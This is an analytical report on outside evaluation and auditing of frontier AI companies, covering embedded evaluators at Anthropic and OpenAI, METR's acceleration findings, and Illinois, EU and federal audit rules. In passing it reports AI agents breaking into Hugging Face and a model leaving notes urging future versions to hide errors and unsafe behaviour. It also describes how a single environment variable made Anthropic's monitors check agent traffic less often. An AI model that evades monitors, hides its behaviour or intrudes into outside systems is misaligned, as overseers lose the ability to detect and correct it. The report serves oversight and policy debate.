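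The most alarming findings in the METR report concern the behaviour of AI agents, while the most damaging facts about people, including the missed warnings in May and June, came from OpenAI itself. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but it was working as OpenAI's adviser. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, pointed out to reporters that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also have intellectual property to protect. Trade secrets may justify cutting a paragraph about how OpenAI trained a model, but they are a poor reason to stop investigators from asking why nobody halted the test.

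## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei went first, committing the company to an ongoing arrangement whatever its competitors did. He called such evaluators key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. OpenAI's Sam Altman responded by promising "employee-like access". Both companies also made promises about publication. Reuters quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI as saying, days later, that they should have "editorial independence".

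Late that month President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that lists independent evaluation among four safety measures. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord doesn't specify how the evaluations should work, so the companies and the evaluators had to negotiate the details. The companies had most of the bargaining power because evaluators can't work inside a company without its permission.

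### What an insider can find

METR ran the first pilot of this kind in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found that changing a single environment variable, a setting that software reads from its host machine, made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. The flaw was in how Anthropic labelled its traffic, so nobody could have found it by sending prompts to Claude from outside.

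*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Jacob Charnock and seven co-authors, uses this example to argue that some risks are very hard to assess remotely. A developer could build a replica of its internal systems for remote evaluators, but its engineers constantly change the real systems, and the evaluators would have trouble verifying that the replica still matched.

The paper also argues that deep access can be safer on site. A remote evaluator needs credentials that work over the internet, which attackers can steal. According to METR's *Updates*, in 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models, although METR believes they got nothing sensitive. On site, the developer can supply the computers, log what evaluators look at and stop them from taking material away. Inspectors from the European Central Bank already work this way, in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting,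 with read-only access to its systems. On-site work therefore addresses much of developers' usual objection to deeper access.

Evaluators already inside a company can also respond faster to an incident, because the company has vetted them, their contract is in place, and they know where to find the records. METR and Redwood had none of these advantages when they arrived at OpenAI in the summer to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

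The arrangement creates new risks for the developer. Evaluators may overhear conversations unrelated to their work, and they may pick up know-how that they would keep even if their reports were redacted. The paper suggests a cooling-off period before an evaluator can join a competitor. US law has a similar rule for certain senior bank examiners, who must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With a strict enough rule, evaluators might be a smaller risk than the company's own employees, who can often move straight to a rival.

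Legal exposure is harder to deal with. An evaluator's notes can become evidence in a lawsuit. A federal court ordered Capital One, for example, to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. While embedded assessment is voluntary, a developer can avoid this risk by refusing evaluators. Charnock and co-authors think developers will mostly have to accept the risk of bad publicity, because an assessment that could never produce bad news would reassure nobody. But they also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. Developers would be most tempted to use such a clause when the findings were worst, so it would be acceptable only if the evaluator could announce that the developer had withdrawn.

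### What the two sides have to settle

The paper identifies seven things to agree on in advance: what the evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what legal terms apply, what they publish, and who hears about serious problems.

The paper recommends that evaluations start with the developer's own use of AI. Evaluators would check whether the company's monitors cover the agents' important actions and whether anyone reviews the alarms. They would test whether agents can get round their restrictions. They would also look for deception and reward hacking in models throughout training, and consider whether current methods of preventing such behaviour will keep working on stronger models. One reason for choosing these areas is that evaluators could start on them now. Evaluations would later cover other areas, such as the security of model weights and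 compliance with any future agreement to slow development.

According to the paper, evaluators need information from computer systems, people and documents. It recommends giving them the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or senior alignment researchers (who study how to make models behave as intended). The developer should also provide anything else evaluators ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them.

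Evaluators can stay for a fixed period, for as long as the work takes, or indefinitely. The developer can choose the timing, or visits can follow a set schedule, respond to an incident, or be unannounced. The paper recommends continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents, because AI companies change quickly. In a second monitoring pilot, for example, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to assess the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding the system while they worked, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

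The paper recommends that both sides sign legal terms before the work starts, covering access, security, the evaluators' independence and their protection from lawsuits. It also calls for a detailed public report at least every quarter, covering the evidence, the uncertainties and any recommendations the developer hasn't yet followed. The developer could redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affected the conclusions. OpenAI's summer pilot fell well short of this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

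The paper proposes that each developer make one senior employee formally accountable for responding when an evaluator finds a serious problem. Unresolved problems would be escalated to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors. The developer would also publish which recommendations it accepted and how it planned to carry them out. If these steps failed, the paper argues, the evaluator should eventually be able to go to a government body.

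### The October negotiations

The companies' first negotiating position was less generous than their leaders' pledges. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. They were worried that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a competitor. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second restriction would be modest if it applied to individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR, which now has agreements with both companies, would have to choose between them.

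Both companies disputed this account, at least in part. Anthropic said it didn't accurately describe all of the company's discussions. According to Anthropic, evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it would keep the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. But those redactions may still cover evaluators' findings, because one of OpenAI's earlier contracts treated anything an assessor discovered by using an unreleased model as confidential.

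Evaluators had already set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter, asking for independent control over findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. On 14 October METR added its own proposal for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

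These conditions would fix many problems in earlier agreements, but they don't remove the main source of pressure on evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR had acknowledged this pressure in its *Frontier Risk Report* and its report on the Hugging Face incident.

### The agreements

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. It is developing three tiers of access, according to Reuters. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Those in the highest tier have similar publication rights and also get access similar to an employee's. Only METR is in that tier so far.

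SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. There is a case for starting new evaluators slowly, because they can make mistakes when they don't know a company's systems. But this also makes SecureBio's review a trial that Anthropic, the company under review, will judge. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

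OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's terms are the clearest because Apollo published its own announcement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* has more on the limits to Apollo's access.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
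|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR employees | Six Apollo researchers |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, with office space and company hardware | Code, data, training results and checkpoints needed to test four claims about agreed models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything that is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or protected intellectual property |
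| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents or its practices | Two reports with Apollo's own methods, conclusions and limitations |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR can question them publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

METR and Apollo have fairly similar rules on redaction, but their access differs more. METR gets what comparable employees get, minus a list of exceptions, while Apollo gets what it needs to test particular claims. An evaluator with METR's terms is more likely to find a problem that nobody had thought to ask about.

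Even METR's short list of exceptions could matter. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR was somewhat reassured that the best models still needed to reason in readable text to do hard tasks. If Anthropic designed a model that could do more of its reasoning without writing it down, that would be a change in architecture, which METR isn't allowed to see. METR might still notice the effects in the model's behaviour, but probably later.

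Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. The claims depend on one another. For example, if a model could hide its reasoning, finding no attempts in the records would prove very little. There are also reasons to doubt some of the claims. UA.News reports that OpenAI caught GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo and OpenAI had earlier found that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them.

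Apollo Research had argued in a 1 October post, *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities*, that evaluators would need persistent, deep access to verify claims like these. Four months is much longer than the few weeks evaluators used to get before a release, but it isn't persistent access, and a model that Apollo clears could behave differently after more training.

METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. It will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results), including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. METR will set the priorities within that run, but OpenAI says in a footnote to the announcement that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October. METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed to another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

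Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training and help OpenAI's researchers fix problems. Its work is mainly for those researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. The work may be useful, but counting it as independent evaluation would be misleading.

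### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Many safety researchers said that OpenAI hadn't delivered the employee-like access Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Real employees can message any colleague and often find out about problems that way. Von Arx added that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots.

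Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Anthropic also had no standards to follow, but a month earlier it had announced terms much closer to Altman's wording. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement referred to its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord requires much less than the pledge, so OpenAI may well have met it.

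Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often gets to approve each member of an evaluation team. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) This objection is weaker, because countries can reject individual nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect industrial secrets, and few people would call the agency's inspections worthless as a result. The important difference is that a country, unlike OpenAI, can't normally decide what an inspection is for. Mother Jones' complaint that OpenAI can set different terms for each organisation is stronger, because this makes it harder for evaluators to hold out together for better terms.

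The rules about employees are the most worrying part of Apollo's agreement. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches the evaluators, the conversation can't become substantive until OpenAI is involved. An employee who wants to report that managers ignored a warning is unlikely to do so on those terms.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this rule, since employees can be wrong and a report shouldn't present rumors as fact. But if a manager approved a risky test in a conversation and nobody wrote it down, Apollo couldn't report that without OpenAI's cooperation. Apollo can at least say that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions,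 which could embarrass OpenAI if Apollo did it often.

Employees also have their own jobs to think about. OpenAI has dismissed three employees, two of whom link their dismissal to contact with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about talking to evaluators. The minimum conditions in the researchers' letter would be more useful if the protection from retaliation also covered staff.

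### METR's report on Anthropic's acceleration

On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most important result of deep access so far. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says the project began well before the company's commitment to embedded evaluators and is separate from it. The assessment still shows what outsiders can learn from inside a company and how much of it they can share.

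METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and, if so, whether AI was the reason. An AI that greatly speeds up AI research could lead to dangerous new abilities before anyone has prepared for them. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's data on training and computing power, studied test results for unreleased models and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

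They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. By that estimate, if the total rate has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at only about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

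Anthropic's employees described a much more dramatic effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered informal polls with little thought, and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount. If AI made 55% of the work on a new model 12 times faster but left the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged, overall progress would be only about twice as fast (1/(0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.0).

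Outsiders would have had trouble reaching METR's conclusion from public information. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that the rate of progress hasn't changed, apart from one jump. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. Anthropic had published its own estimate of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's is higher because it includes newer models. Mowshowitz also says that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. The team changed its mind after seeing the data, which is good evidence that the access was worth having.

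Readers can't check METR's reasoning, though. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful for its conclusions. The cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power, that might slow Anthropic down. METR could say only that it had seen no major bottlenecks likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, that its view had changed several times during the project, and that it wasn't confident in the answer. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than METR would like. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration, and METR's team disagreed among themselves on some points.

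McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would have hurt Anthropic commercially and given other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That would have increased the risk METR was studying. This is a better argument than most appeals to trade secrets, because here the commercial secret is also the dangerous information. But it doesn't justify showing the evidence only to METR. Anthropic could have shown the unredacted report to a government institute or a second evaluator under the same confidentiality rules, and let them say publicly whether they agreed with METR.

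This report also doesn't show that Anthropic will let evaluators publish whatever they find. The finding that its models were improving twice as fast was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and the news would please many investors. An evaluation that found a serious failure in Anthropic's safeguards would be a harder test of its willingness to let evaluators publish.

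METR's findings may have consequences under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will respond as its models become more dangerous. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report but doesn't claim to have written it, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stands against the policy, along with new safety and security measures. Anthropic wrote the policy and will decide whether it has crossed the threshold. METR can't overrule that decision, but it can publicly disagree.

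## Audits required by law

Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators in because their leaders promised to, and the White House accord is also voluntary. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The bill passed the state House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement starts a year later.

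The requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

### What the auditor checks

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework, a document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model may be dangerous, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious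 crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The audit would therefore not cover a chatbot that encouraged a user's suicide.

Each year an independent auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The auditor mainly checks whether the company kept its own promises, because the Act lists the framework's topics but sets no limit on risk. Suppose one company promises never to release a model that gives novices measurable help with a biological weapon, and another promises only to consider extra safeguards for such a model. Both pass if they do what they said. If the stricter company breaks its promise, it can fail even if its model is safer than its rival's. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less. A company can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

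The audit still has some substance because the auditor must check compliance with the whole section of the Act, and the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who found that a company had called a model safe based on a test it knew was broken could report a violation. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have enough power to carry it out. If Anthropic put its Responsible Scaling Policy into its framework, an auditor would have to examine whether the company had applied its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" as written.

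The audit covers only some of the Act's obligations, although law firm summaries such as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describe it as covering them in general. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and must not retaliate against whistleblowers, but those duties are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them. It seems odd that the required audit leaves out incident reporting.

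### Who audits, and what happens next

The developer chooses the auditor, pays the fee, and can hire a different auditor after a harsh report. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. It doesn't need a licence, so an accounting firm that hired a few specialists might qualify. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether free use of the developer's models or a separate consulting contract would count.

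The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The Act gives the auditor no explicit right to interview staff or run tests on a model, both of which METR has done at Anthropic.

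The developer must publish the report with a summary within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of information it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the redacted version. The Act gives them no right to the full report, so they would need another legal route to the redacted text.

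A bad report doesn't require the developer to fix anything or hold back a model. It could still lead to a fine, because a developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the law, and the auditor's list of deviations would give the Attorney General most of the evidence needed for a case. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just large enough to be covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and bad publicity would probably cost it more.

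### Europe's rule on outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce each model's "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control. Companies can show that they have done so by following the Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, as CSET explains, and companies may demonstrate compliance by other means, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign it. The Act's obligations are legally binding, however, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

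Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model, in addition to the company's own staff, before it goes on the market. The signatory uses the results to help decide whether the risks are acceptable. It may proceed only if it finds that they are, and it must tell the EU's AI Office whether and how the outside evaluators' input affected that finding. The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, as in Illinois, but under the chapter it must justify them to a regulator.

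There are two exceptions. The first is that a company doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is at least about as safe as a reference model. The new model must not create a materially different way for harm to happen, must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and must have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. This is sensible for small, cheap models, and a new flagship should fail the test because it would outscore its predecessors. But the company makes the comparison itself. The reference model can also be one that was on sale before the Code came out in July 2025, and so never went through the Code's assessment, provided that the company knows the model well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

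The other exception is for a company that looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The company must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Companies could rely on this exception often, because few organisations have the necessary expertise and security, and several developers may want the same ones in the same month. A developer that offered poor terms might also find no evaluators. Developers would have to justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office, so the effect of the requirement depends heavily on how sceptically the office reads their explanations.

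The Code also protects some researchers after a model is on sale. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. A company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. These terms are much better for an evaluator than the OpenAI contract that required written approval before publication. But they cover only evaluators the company has accepted under its published criteria, so a journalist who tests a model uninvited couldn't count on them.

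### The rest of the United States

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports that neither California's law nor New York's requires an independent audit. Large developers in those states must describe how they use third parties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

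| Law | Status | Outside scrutiny it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Yearly compliance audit, plus a licensed verifier's judgement of safety at the largest developers |

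The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most ambitious of these. Its lead sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, took it from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

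Part of the bill copies the Illinois audit requirement almost word for word, with some improvements. The auditor would get access to staff and computer systems as well as documents. Each day of a violation would count as a separate violation, so a company that ignored the audit requirement for a year could owe $365 million. The bill is muddled about redactions. One clause would give federal officials only the redacted audit report, while another would require the developer to send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security an unredacted copy of anything it had redacted.

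For the largest companies, the bill would also require an assessment of safety itself. A developer with revenue above $5 billion over three years and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary, the kind of body that Kalkar and colleagues wrote about. At least every six months, the verifier would assess whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including for models it used only internally. The government and the company would receive the report at the same time, so the company could not negotiate over a draft before officials saw the result.

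Safeguards are "adequate" here if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Read literally, this definition would pass a model with a one in 1,000 chance of killing a million people if it were expected to save 2,000 lives through better medicines, since the expected number of deaths is 1,000. Many people would reject that trade. Nobody can reliably estimate either the benefits or the risk, so two competent verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

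Under the bill, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and the developer had failed to make the recommended fix. This rule is meant to keep verifiers honest, but the threat is weaker than it looks because catastrophes are rare. If lax work led to a 2% chance each year of a failure that anyone noticed, the verifier would still have about an 82% chance of keeping its licence for ten years (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). The rule also gives verifiers a reason to list every conceivable weakness to protect their licences.

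Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promoted this model, prefers competing verifiers to a fixed set of tests because the verifiers can update their methods as the science changes. It welcomed the bill but objected that the government could force companies to fix gaps "only once a catastrophe is imminent". OpenAI supports the requirement for outside verification but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

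### What a thorough audit would include

None of these laws specifies how sure an auditor has to be. The four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* would let readers tell a light review from a deep one. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level, which the best current practice already reached, as a minimum for all frontier AI, and they want the leading companies to reach the next level soon. At that level, an auditor would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and consider risks across the whole company. An Illinois auditor could satisfy the law with a fairly trusting review of documents or with something much more demanding, and the public might not be able to tell which from the words "substantially complied". The Act does require the report to describe the audit's methods, which will help if the developer doesn't redact much of it.

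The proposal covers the whole organisation because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. For example, a test that found no problems in the public GPT-5.6 Sol could have misled people in this way before the Hugging Face attack. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as software. They include four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The Illinois audit is broad within the company, covering internal use and management, but it leaves out most social effects because they aren't catastrophic risks as the Act defines them.

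A yearly report is also a poor fit for companies that release a new model every couple of months. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and that the conclusion should lapse when those conditions change. For example, a conclusion that relied on a particular monitoring system would lapse when the company replaced that system. Yearly reviews would still suit things that change slowly, like management culture, while new releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews.

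The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to carry out audits if the law required them. That is a reason to be careful with their views on how much auditing is needed. It matters less for their account of current practice, which is unflattering to the same organisations.

### The warning from New York City

New York City already requires AI audits on a smaller scale. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or screens job applicants. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must post a summary of the results online.

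The audit consists mostly of dividing each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no passing mark, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the software.

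Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. The city's rules cover software only if it replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor, and each employer decides whether that describes its own hiring. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website is breaking the law, has decided that its recruiters have the final say, or doesn't use such software at all.

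The penalties also discourage honesty. An employer whose software had a low ratio for black applicants would have to publish evidence for a discrimination lawsuit to avoid a first fine of at most $500.

City officials did little to find out who was complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints about hiring software in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

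Illinois has avoided the worst of these mistakes. Its law determines which companies are covered by their computing power and revenue, which are much less open to interpretation than the role of software in a hiring decision. Large developers also have to register with the state, which will publish the list, so a reporter could quickly check which companies had posted an audit. A posted audit may still be poor, though, and the Act doesn't require any official to check the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" to do this, modelled on the board that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal.

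### Auditors who depend on their clients

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron and failed to report its fraud. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) use the firm as their main warning in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Andersen earned millions from Enron in consulting fees on top of its audit fees and, by their account, didn't want to upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001 and Andersen the following year.

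Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue. Andersen could easily have done without the client, though the partners who handled the account had much more at stake. An AI auditor would be in a weaker position. The chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to its rules. With so few possible clients, an auditor could lose much of its business if it got a reputation for being difficult.

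The Illinois rule against fees that depend on the result wouldn't have helped with Enron. Even without such a fee, Andersen was under pressure to issue a clean report because it wanted Enron's business the next year. SB 315 still lets the developer control the auditor's future fees.

There is good experimental evidence that changing who picks and pays auditors affects what they report and how much the audited firms pollute. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required them to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates; the true figure was 59%. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central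 fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the new method of payment. Repeat checks would also be much harder to do on an AI company's safety culture than on factory emissions.

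Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar fund for AI. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, which is comparable to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and would choose and pay the assessors. But the industry's own Frontier Model Forum would start the fund, and contributions would be voluntary, so a company that disliked its assessments could stop paying.

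A legislature could close that gap, and Illinois already has most of what it would need to do so. SB 315 requires each large developer to pay a share of the state's cost of administering the Act. Illinois could charge developers for the audits in the same way and have a public office assign the auditors.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, explain why it should help to have a public body assign auditors. Auditors chosen by their clients have a reason to be lenient, because they want to be chosen again. If a public body appoints them instead, the same motive gives them a reason to do good work. The paper compares audits in nine industries, including aviation, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Governments tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the risks were severe, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the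 market. The paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internals, and leave audits of governance and security to private firms under public supervision.

Their comparison covers who does the auditing but doesn't measure how well it works. Stein and colleagues estimate that public auditing in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff. The chairs of the EU drafting group urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and warned that it would have to hire faster and more flexibly to do so. A public office without enough experts could assign auditors but would struggle to judge their work.

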